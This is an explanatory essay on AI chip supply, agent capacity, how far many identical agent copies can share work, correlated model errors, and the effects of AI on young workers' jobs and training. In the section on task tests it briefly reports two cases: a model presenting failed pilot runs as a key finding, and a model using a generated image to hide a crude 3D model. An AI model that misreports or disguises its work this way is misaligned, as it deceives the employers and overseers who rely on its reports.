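An AI chip joins an advanced processor to high-bandwidth memory through a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor manufacturing. Chip designers could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone and laptop makers. They have few other buyers to outbid for memory and packaging, so getting more of those requires new production lines.

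Running the chips takes a lot of electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips at the start of 2026 had the computing capacity of 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Artificial Analysis expects power to be the limit, so it ranks systems by the number of agents they can serve per megawatt. Blackwell systems served many more agents per megawatt than the previous generation, Hopper. A data centre with a fixed power supply can therefore run more agents by replacing Hopper chips with Blackwell ones.

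Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, uses 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Tripling the world's stock of AI chips, which is equivalent to 15 million H100s, would take 43 more sites like it, at a cost of $1.5 trillion. Newer chips would reduce both the number of sites and the total cost. Most of the strain falls on the US power grid, because 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

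### How fast the number is growing

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 3.3-fold | Since 2022 |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 2.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |
| Number of agents the chips can run | 4.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |

Sales that grow 2.5-fold a year double about every nine months, the rate in the title of Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The total stock grew faster for a while because sales surged in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold growth for the most recent year, which suggests that the stock's growth is slowing to the pace of sales.

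Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the number of agents the world's chips can run has grown faster than their raw computing power. Chip makers usually advertise operations per second, but an agent with a long context spends much of its time waiting for memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore also compares chips by their memory and the links between chips. On this measure, the world's chips could run about 77% more agents per unit of processing power than a year earlier. If much of that gain came from the switch from Hopper to Blackwell, it may not happen again next year.

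Dean's April 2025 forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* is a useful check on predictions like these. Dean expected memory and packaging to limit production, and forecast that the world's stock of AI chips would equal 18 million H100s by the end of 2025. The count a few days into 2026 was just over 15 million. Dean also forecast 100 million by the end of 2027, which the actual stock would reach if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

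Dean's count of copies is less well supported. Dean forecasts that in early 2027 one leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run 300,000 AI researchers, each thinking roughly 20 times as fast as a person. Dean had to guess the size of the model, the design of the chips and the company's share of the world's supply, and says this part of the forecast depends heavily on the scenario's very rapid AI progress.

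### A shortage now, perhaps a glut later

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that demand for tokens was growing faster than supply. For a fixed model and context length, the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens customers used was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all suppliers. If both trends continued, demand would roughly triple relative to supply every year.

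Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens would be needed if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day, and some Apple engineers had an allowance that would buy 25 million a day from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million engineers at those rates would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. With the longest contexts, the Blackwell chips could supply only 500 million a second.

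Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that in a shortage, the largest models will become more expensive, firms will reserve them for valuable work such as coding, and everyone else will move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. In November, Epoch AI still said that demand for chips exceeded supply.

The rationing is better evidence of a shortage than the growth rates are. If agents spend most of their tokens rereading, a tenfold rise in tokens may take much less than ten times the chip time. Some of the growth may also have come from small models, which need few chips.

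Li and Bye worry about the opposite problem, that there will be too few customers for the new computing power. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if a fifth of the new computing power served customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Prices would have to fall by 60% to 80% for customers to buy all of that work with $1 trillion. A reader, Duane McMullen, objected that today's prices are a poor guide because they are falling so fast. But they are falling partly because each answer needs less computing than before. That lets the same chips run more agents, so developers would need even more customers.

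In a glut, prices could fall far before anyone switched the chips off. New Carlisle cost about $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing power. Spread over five years of constant use, that is $1.14 an hour, while the electricity costs about 13 cents an hour, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Once the site is built, its owner loses less by renting out the chips for 20 cents an hour than by leaving them idle. Investors would lose a lot of money and might stop building, but the agents already running would be very cheap.

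There may well be enough work for all these agents if their price is low enough. If all 100 million American knowledge workers used 3.1 days of agent work for each day they worked themselves, as OpenAI's research staff do, they would need the equivalent of 310 million full-time workers, which is well within Li and Bye's range. But at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, this would cost about $235,000 a year per knowledge worker, or $23.5 trillion in all. Few employers could pay that, so agents would have to become many times cheaper before ordinary offices used them as much as OpenAI does.

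AI workers could also be scarce for some kinds of work and plentiful for others. The same chips can run 11 to 57 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on the most capable models. The shortage of chips may protect people for years if only the best models can do their jobs, but it gives much less protection to people whose jobs a cheap model can do. A firm can already get that model's weights for free and run it on a small share of a chip.

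## Whether many identical copies do the work of many people

Chips that can run a hundred million agents provide a hundred million workers only if a single agent can do a job well enough for an employer to accept its work. The agents also have to split large jobs without repeating each other's work or all making the same mistake.

### How well one copy works

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which six models attempted tasks that people at Epoch AI do regularly. According to Stewart, there were 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design and short research reports to planning experiments. Each model had about as much background as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. It made one attempt at each task, without help.

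Epoch graded the results by the share of its requirements for employees that they met, and it would hand a task over only at a score of 100%. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A model can earn many of its points on the easier requirements and still spoil the work. For instance, Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low token limit that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

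In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

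This is a small test at one employer, and models may have failed some tasks because they lacked knowledge specific to the firm. The way Epoch chooses tasks also makes it more likely that models will fail every task. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered, models will keep failing the remaining ones, even as they take over more of the work.

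The Remote Labor Index draws on a wider range of employers, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes a client's brief and a professional's finished work, and human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. When the index first appeared, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026) covered these results in *Import AI 464* in early July, months before Fable 5.2 came out.

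Some of the rise probably came from a more favourable test setup. Agents in the newer tests had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out.

Stricter grading gives much lower figures. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test by Artificial Analysis with 91 tasks from office projects lasting several weeks. The models had to find what they needed in thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5 did best, but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

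In the freelance results from the Remote Labor Index, agents' chance of success doesn't fall as tasks get longer. The half-life formula, which Ord proposed in 2025 and Stakenborg used to compare costs, assumes that it does. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. An employer therefore can't divide work between people and agents by length alone, and has to find out which kinds of job the agents can do.

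### Which jobs a hundred copies can share

The insurer's 12,000 claims are easy to divide because the answer to one claim doesn't depend on the answer to another. A new payroll system is harder to divide because somebody has to decide how to store employees' hours before anyone can write the code that calculates their pay. If that decision is wrong, much of the later work is wasted.

Suppose a job contains *S* hours of work that must happen in sequence and *P* hours that any number of copies can share. With *n* copies,

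time to finish = *S* + *P*/*n*

Under Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, the part of a job that must be done in sequence limits how much extra copies can speed it up. If a job takes one agent 100 hours, and all but 10 of those hours can be split evenly among copies, ten copies finish in 19 hours and a hundred copies in 10.9. The job always takes at least 10 hours, so the speedup is never more than tenfold.

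The formula leaves out the work of combining the copies' results. If one coordinating agent takes three minutes to read and merge each copy's contribution, extra copies eventually slow the job down.

| Copies | Hours to finish, no merging | Hours to finish, three minutes' merging per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 19 | 19.5 |
| 42 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 60.1 |

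If the copies instead merged their work in pairs, then merged the results in pairs, and so on, a thousand copies would need only ten rounds. At three minutes a round, merging would add half an hour instead of 50 hours. This works only if a merged piece is no harder to read than either of the two that went into it, which is more plausible for a list of checked claims than for the design of a payroll system.

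The sequential part slows the work much more than it raises the cost. An employer has to pay 99 human specialists while they wait for a decision, but can start the copies after it is made. A supplier can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. At 30 times the normal speed, the 10 sequential hours would take 20 minutes. But running faster does not shorten the wait for concrete to set or a client to reply.

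### A million researchers on one problem

The forecasts of explosive growth depend heavily on research, where repeating the same work is close to worthless. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from this difference between research and production. A country that doubles its factories and workers can make at least twice as many goods by repeating what it already does, whereas two research teams that write the same paper produce only one idea.

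The usual growth models allow for some duplicated effort, so twice as many researchers may make progress less than twice as fast. But in these models, each further doubling still speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools like this parallelization technology, a term that also covers software for coordinating teams of agents.

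In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities:

useful effort = min(*R*, *P*)

where *R* is the research effort available and *P*, in this formula, is the amount that current tools can put to use at once. Imagine a laboratory that starts with 1,000 AI researchers and has the tools to use 100,000. If the number of researchers grows tenfold a year while the limit only triples, the limit makes no difference for the first three years. After four years, the laboratory has 10 million researchers and can use 8.1 million. A year later it has 100 million and can use 24 million.

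If the limit grows at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the conventional forecasts still hold. If it grows more slowly than the supply but faster than technology, progress accelerates less sharply. If it grows no faster than technology, automated research may raise the growth rate once, without further acceleration.

Even with a vast number of chips, a developer could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell calculates that even if each weight in a model with 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross the device that stored them. So a developer has to choose experiments, and the results of the early ones determine which later ones are worth running. Training is also partly sequential, since each adjustment to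 the weights builds on the last.

Identical copies can start with the same background, share code and experiment records, and understand each other without years of education. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. AI researchers could also speed up progress without growing in number, by getting better at choosing experiments. They also presumably won't leave to start a competitor.

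Nobody has measured how fast the limit grows, and Trammell doesn't claim that it will prevent an explosion. His argument is strongest for a single narrow goal, such as making one kind of model cheaper to train. Across science as a whole, a million researchers could work on thousands of diseases and materials without repeating each other's work. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start duplicating work.

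### When a team beats a single agent

Some smaller experiments already compare teams of agents with single agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a team. Every arrangement had the same tools and token budget, so a team could not do better just by using more tokens.

A team of agents with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could look into revenue, costs and market conditions separately. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task where each step changed what was possible next. The agents used tokens on messages to each other and had fewer left for the plan.

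How the agents were organised also mattered. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately and never compared results amplified errors about 17-fold, while agents with a coordinator amplified them about 4-fold. Teams also tended to help little or not at all once a single agent could succeed at about 45% of the tasks. Teams could therefore become less useful as models improve, though employers would probably respond by giving the teams harder jobs. The models tested are now old, and developers have since put a lot of work into running agents together.

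A firm that cares more about results than cost may still prefer a team of agents. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several sub-agents beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own research test. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of finding information online, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of a team's advantage may therefore come from processing more text than one agent's context can hold, rather than from good teamwork.

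### Mistakes that every copy makes

Employers often have a second person check important work, on the assumption that the two won't overlook the same thing. If ten reviewers each miss a fault 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the reviewers are ten copies that always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 20%.

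Two copies of a model with the same instructions can follow different lines of reasoning, because the model calculates a probability for each possible next token and the software usually picks one partly at random. But the copies have the same weights, and therefore the same gaps in what they know.

Suppose there are 10% of faults that the model can't detect, and that each copy misses one in nine of the rest by chance. Each copy then misses 20% of all faults.

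| Reviewers | All miss it, independent mistakes | All miss it, half of mistakes shared | All miss it, identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% | 20% |

In the middle column, the second copy is well worth paying for and the other eight achieve almost nothing.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern when a model tried to repair real software faults up to 250 times each. One attempt solved 15.9% of the problems, and at least one of the 250 attempts solved 56%. If every attempt had independently had a 15.9% chance of success on every problem, ten attempts would have solved 82% of them and 250 would have solved practically all. Extra copies clearly helped, but none of them solved the remaining 44%. The model was much weaker than today's, so the percentages are out of date.

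The same question applies to the freelance projects. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If every new attempt had a 15.8% chance of success, an accepted project would cost at most about $950 on average, not counting the cost of checking the results. But if the copies always fail on the same 202 projects, a client with one of those projects could pay for a hundred attempts and get nothing usable.

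Shared weaknesses make it harder for copies to check each other. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched human judges on older models. On newer models, the judge accepted far too much work, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI agents are bad at operating professional software. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

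### When everyone hires the same judgement

Shared mistakes matter more when many firms rely on one model. Researchers call this reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms choosing from the same applicants. Each firm can rank them with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the two firms together can end up with worse staff when both use the algorithm than when both use their recruiters, even if the algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter and each firm does better by using it whatever the other does. This can happen because firms that share a ranking overlook the same good applicant, whom one of two separate recruiters might have spotted.

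Identical copies can also hurt applicants. If ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, almost every good applicant gets an offer from at least one of them. If all ten use copies of one model with the same instructions, they may all reject the same good applicants, up to 20% of the total, even though each employer is as accurate as before.

Buying models from several developers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guesses among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to make the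 same errors when they came from different developers.

### Different instructions, and the use of sameness

A firm can make copies of one model behave less alike by giving them different jobs. One copy could check the arithmetic in a claim, a second could look for exclusions in the policy, and a third could try to argue that the claim is fraudulent. The critic in the freelance tests worked this way, reviewing each draft as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. So a copy can find many of another copy's mistakes, but it can't be trusted to confirm that none are left. Different instructions mostly reduce mistakes caused by inattention, and do less to correct facts the model has wrong.

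Trammell thinks that sameness severely limits what copies can do at present. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects this limitation to be temporary, because developers can alter a model's weights much more freely than anyone can alter a brain. Copies trained further on different material, or left to learn from different work, could eventually vary more than the members of a human team do. They would then coordinate less easily than identical copies, and the developer would have to pay for the extra training.

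Sameness is useful in much work. Two customers with the same claim should get the same answer, which is hard to guarantee with 200 human assessors who have different habits and tire at different times. An employer can also test one copy on a thousand old claims and get a fair idea of how all 200 copies will perform on similar ones. A correction to the shared instructions reaches every copy at once, whereas 200 people would need retraining.

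A repeated mistake is also easier for a person to find than a scattered one. Suppose the copies mishandle every claim that involves a shared driveway, and 300 of the 12,000 claims do. A person who rechecks a random 5% of all claims will see about 15 of the mishandled ones, and the chance of seeing none is roughly one in five million. The same check has a 95% chance of missing a single careless slip by a human assessor. But the insurer has to use people or a very different model to recheck the claims, because another copy would probably make the same mistake.

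## What has happened to jobs, pay and the training of beginners

Employment in the United States has kept growing since companies began selling AI models that can do office work. But fewer people in their early twenties now work in the occupations where AI can do the most. Economists disagree about how much of this decline was caused by AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could affect, and divided them into five groups.

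Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, though, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

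Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The gap in base pay between more and less exposed jobs has changed little, but the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up much of the pay in many exposed occupations.

The effect on jobs also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the model does a task for someone or helps them do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where the model mostly does the task, while employment was flat or rising in those where it mostly helps, especially for experienced workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates these figures monthly, also tracks home health aides, whose work AI can do little of. Young aides have seen larger job gains than older ones.

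The size of the gap is uncertain. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell to 9 points. In a second sample of firms it fell to 6 points, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. But if AI is best at the knowledge that colleges teach, as it may be, this adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

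A large government survey also shows a much smaller gap than the payroll data, 2.2 points compared with 13.2 between 2022 and 2024. The results are similar for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. ADP's customers include few very small firms, so some young people may have found work at employers outside the sample.

### Interest rates, remote work or AI

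Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame interest rates for the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service. They are economists at Google, which sells AI and so has a stake in the answer, but their argument about timing is good. Almost half of the fall had happened by June 2023. Companies could not build ChatGPT into their own software until March 2023, and the models still made many mistakes. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations had peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates.

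A general hiring freeze can make it look as if employers are avoiding young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. After a year with no hiring or dismissals, the group aged 22 to 25 has lost its 25-year-olds and gained no new 22-year-olds, so it is a quarter smaller. Each older group has lost its oldest members but gained the same number from the group below. The age pattern in the payroll data is therefore weak evidence that AI is affecting jobs, unless employers have become less willing to hire beginners in particular.

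The evidence on whether AI has reduced openings for beginners in particular is mixed. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in occupations exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel. Berger and colleagues, whose work the economist Enrique Ide cites, found an 18% drop in advertisements for entry-level office jobs in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

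*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) replies that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In its August data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged. This test is imperfect because the sensitivity measure comes from earlier rate changes that mainly affected goods-producing industries. The paper's better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

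The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed in 2020 and have since lost about 30. Reversing the pandemic boom accounts for about 13 points of that loss, which leaves about 17 to explain. Remote work is another possible cause, since new staff may be harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI in online career profiles and job advertisements, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the payroll data.

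Other studies measure different things:

- **Unemployment among graduates.** Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.
- **Denmark.** Humlum and Vestergaard found essentially no effect of AI on individuals' earnings or hours. Early-career employment fell there too, but their comparison of workplaces did not point to AI as the cause.
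- **Sweden.** The central bank raised rates seven months before ChatGPT appeared, which helps to separate the two explanations. A study of public job advertisements described in ProMarket found little evidence of an effect from ChatGPT.
- **Britain and freelance work.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which British firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

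The American results conflict less than they seem to. If a graduate who wanted to write software takes a job in a shop instead, young people's employment in an exposed occupation falls, but unemployment does not rise. This may still be a serious loss for the graduate.

Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain much of the early decline. AI is a more plausible cause of the later widening, because models were far more capable by then, but nobody has shown how much of it AI caused.

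### What workers have handed over

Surveys can pick up changes that haven't yet affected the number of jobs. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed American adults, run with the polling company Ipsos. Of these, 20% said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, reported by 7.1% of workers.

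This doesn't mean that AI has replaced a fifth of colleagues and contractors, because a task that took an hour a month counts as much as one that kept a contractor busy all year, and several members of a team can report the same change. AI usually does only part of a task. Even in software and systems design, where workers use it most, only 10% of those who do such work said that AI does all or nearly all of it. Workers used about two-thirds of AI's output with minor changes at most, but about one in six of the tasks they did with AI now takes longer.

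The time savings are modest for many people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 31% of recent users thought AI had saved them one to two hours, and a quarter thought it had saved less than an hour. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week. These estimates may be inaccurate, because people are poor at judging how long a task would have taken without help.

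An employer that saves time this way may need fewer people, or it may sell more. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a study for OpenAI, estimates which is more likely in each of about 900 American occupations. The estimates depend on how much of the work AI could affect, whether the job needs a person for legal, physical or personal reasons, and how much more customers would buy if the price fell.

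Suppose AI reduces both the labour in a product and its price by 10%. If customers buy 15% more, the total work needed rises by 3.5% (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035). If they buy only 5% more, it falls by 5.5%. Richmond expects demand for software, among other products, to grow a lot.

| Group of occupations | Share of US jobs | Work AI could affect | Work already reflected in ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 |
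|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk of automation | 18% | 90% | 24% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Likely to reorganise, perhaps with fewer jobs | 24% | 67% | 15% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72% | 23% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27% | 6% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

Unemployment rose most in the jobs where Richmond expects the least change. AI use is almost as high in the jobs that could grow as in those at risk, so it doesn't distinguish between the two groups either.

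The groups are based on weak evidence. An OpenAI model estimated how customers would respond to lower prices and classified jobs by whether they need a person. The usage figures come from consumer ChatGPT accounts in the second half of 2025, so they leave out companies' own AI systems and the newest agents. The unemployment figures assign jobless people to their most recent occupation, so the table can easily leave out graduates who are struggling to find a first job.

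### What national totals can hide

National figures on productivity and income cover the whole economy, but they are of little use for identifying causes. Productivity, or output per hour of work, rises when AI helps people work faster, but also when the least productive firms close, and the national figure combines both effects.

Labour's share of income in the United States has been declining since about 2000, long before firms could rent AI agents, so a further fall would not by itself be evidence of AI's effect.

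Labour's share of gross income could fall even if AI replaced no workers. For example, chip makers' profits could rise faster than wages. Companies are also buying a lot of equipment that quickly wears out or becomes obsolete, and gross income includes the money needed to replace it. Labour's share of income after subtracting that money could be steadier.

Epoch AI estimates that official statistics understate US economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. Counting that income would raise measured output and, if most of it is profit, further reduce labour's share. But the added income would come from Nvidia's chip sales, so it wouldn't be evidence that the customers using those chips have become more productive.

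Changes among young workers are too small to stand out in such figures. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point gap between those groups and the rest, it would amount to only about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

### Learning a job that agents can do

A shortage of beginners' jobs could do far more harm later, because people learn much of their skill on the job. Junior lawyers review documents and junior bankers prepare figures while watching how more experienced colleagues handle difficult cases. Surgery already has a similar problem, because surgeons using robotic systems need less help from trainees. A chief of surgery told the researcher Matt Beane that many new surgeons lacked the experience to do the work.

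Becker's formula for the training wage shows why firms might stop offering this experience. His trainee could produce 100 a day and cost 30 to train, so the firm could pay 70. If an agent can do the same routine work for 20, the trainee's work is worth only 20 to the firm. Subtracting the cost of training would then leave a wage of minus 10, so the trainee would have to pay the firm 10 a day to work. Most beginners can't afford that, even if the skill would repay them many times over.

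In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Garicano and Rayo study when AI makes this bargain between one expert and one novice unworkable. Ide, in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), examines how the whole economy changes when such bargains become rarer. Garicano and Rayo's approach suits a law firm deciding whether to take on a trainee. Ide's model also includes the loss to everyone who might later have learned from that trainee, which the firm has no reason to consider.

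In Ide's model, everyone spends 20 years as a novice and 20 as an expert. Producing anything requires an expert's skill and some routine work, which a novice or a machine can do. Novices who do more routine work meet more experts. When they become experts, their skill equals that of the best expert they met or the quality of their own best idea, whichever is higher.

Cheaper machines immediately help current experts but also reduce the number of experts each novice meets. The next generation is therefore less skilled than it would have been, and has less to teach. In the worst case, novices expect to learn so little that they demand higher wages, firms replace more of them with machines, and the stock of skill shrinks.

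Firms automate more than is good for society, for two reasons. Novices have no savings to pay for training, and they can't tell in advance which experts are worth learning from, so the best experts can't charge more for teaching.

Ide estimates the loss of annual growth, in percentage points, as

loss = 100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a* × *x*^(1/*θ*))^(*θ*/*T*)]

where *g* is growth before automation, *a* is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over, *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on skill, *θ* measures how widely experts differ, and *T* is the length of each career stage in years. Ide sets *g* at 2%, *x* at 65%, *θ* at 0.5 and *T* at 20.

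If AI takes over 30% of entry-level tasks, *a* × *x*² is 0.3 × 0.65², or about 0.127. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.873, and raising that to the power of 0.025 gives 0.9966. Annual growth in income per person would then be 0.35 percentage points lower, and income per person would take about 42 years to double instead of 35.

Ide compares these losses with two forecasts of the one-off gain from adopting AI, and assumes that the gain arrives in 2035.

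| Entry-level tasks automated | Loss of annual growth | One-off gain | Gain used up by | Output in 2100, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 points | 0.71% | 2050 | 2.7% lower |
| 30% | 0.35 points | 7% | 2055 | 14.2% lower |

Even if new junior jobs appeared after 20 years, the skill lost in the meantime would be just enough to cancel the 7% gain and slightly more than enough to cancel the smaller one.

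Ide calls these rough illustrations, not forecasts. Other plausible values for *x* and *θ* give losses from 0.006 to 0.54 points. The calculation assumes that all entry-level tasks are equally instructive, that novices don't learn from each other, and that AI doesn't speed up invention. It also assumes that AI replaces only beginners. If AI could soon do experts' work too, a shortage of human experts would reduce output much less, though it would still matter to people who had hoped to become experts.

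The damage to employers might appear sooner. Firms that automate too many junior office jobs will eventually suffer themselves, according to research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta reported by Fortune (2026). A firm could try to avoid this by hiring experienced staff from its rivals, but that fails if its rivals have also stopped training people.

### When AI helps beginners learn

AI can make up for some of the lost experience. In an extension of Ide's model, experts can consult an AI co-pilot, and their effective skill is the higher of their own and the AI's. If the co-pilot's skill is 60, an expert with a skill of 40 can work at 60, while one with a skill of 80 gains nothing. This limits the damage if people stop learning from each other.

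But a novice who expects to have the co-pilot later has less reason to accept low pay in order to learn. Some who would have reached 80 may settle for 60. Ide finds that this can move an economy from steady growth to stagnation. If the AI could explain its advice well enough for novices to learn from it, co-pilots would no longer discourage learning. If the co-pilot kept improving faster than people would have, it could also replace human learning as the source of growth. The worst outcome would occur if the co-pilot improved quickly, discouraged people from learning, and then stopped improving.

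Tools that help beginners do the work themselves look more promising. If software catches a novice's mistakes, experts spend less time supervising, so firms have a reason to hire more novices, and more skill gets passed on. In a customer support study that Ide cites, an AI assistant raised the productivity of less skilled and less experienced staff by 30%, twice the average gain. This shows that AI can help beginners perform better, but not that they would keep the skill without it.

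### Fewer computer science students

Students may already be responding to the shortage of junior jobs. Enrolment in computer science at American colleges fell in 2026, though the fall has several possible explanations.

Students may fear that AI agents will do the work they are training for. They may also have been reacting to the slump in technology hiring that began in 2022, whatever caused it. Some may have moved to new degrees in AI or data science that colleges count under other subjects. Visa rules could also affect graduate enrollment, which depends heavily on foreign students. Computing was until recently one of the fastest-growing subjects, so some decline would not be surprising.

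Students can also misjudge which jobs will exist when they graduate. Someone who started a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030. If employers still need experienced engineers to direct and check agents, today's fall in enrolment could leave them with too few graduates to train.

### How the evidence fits the four views

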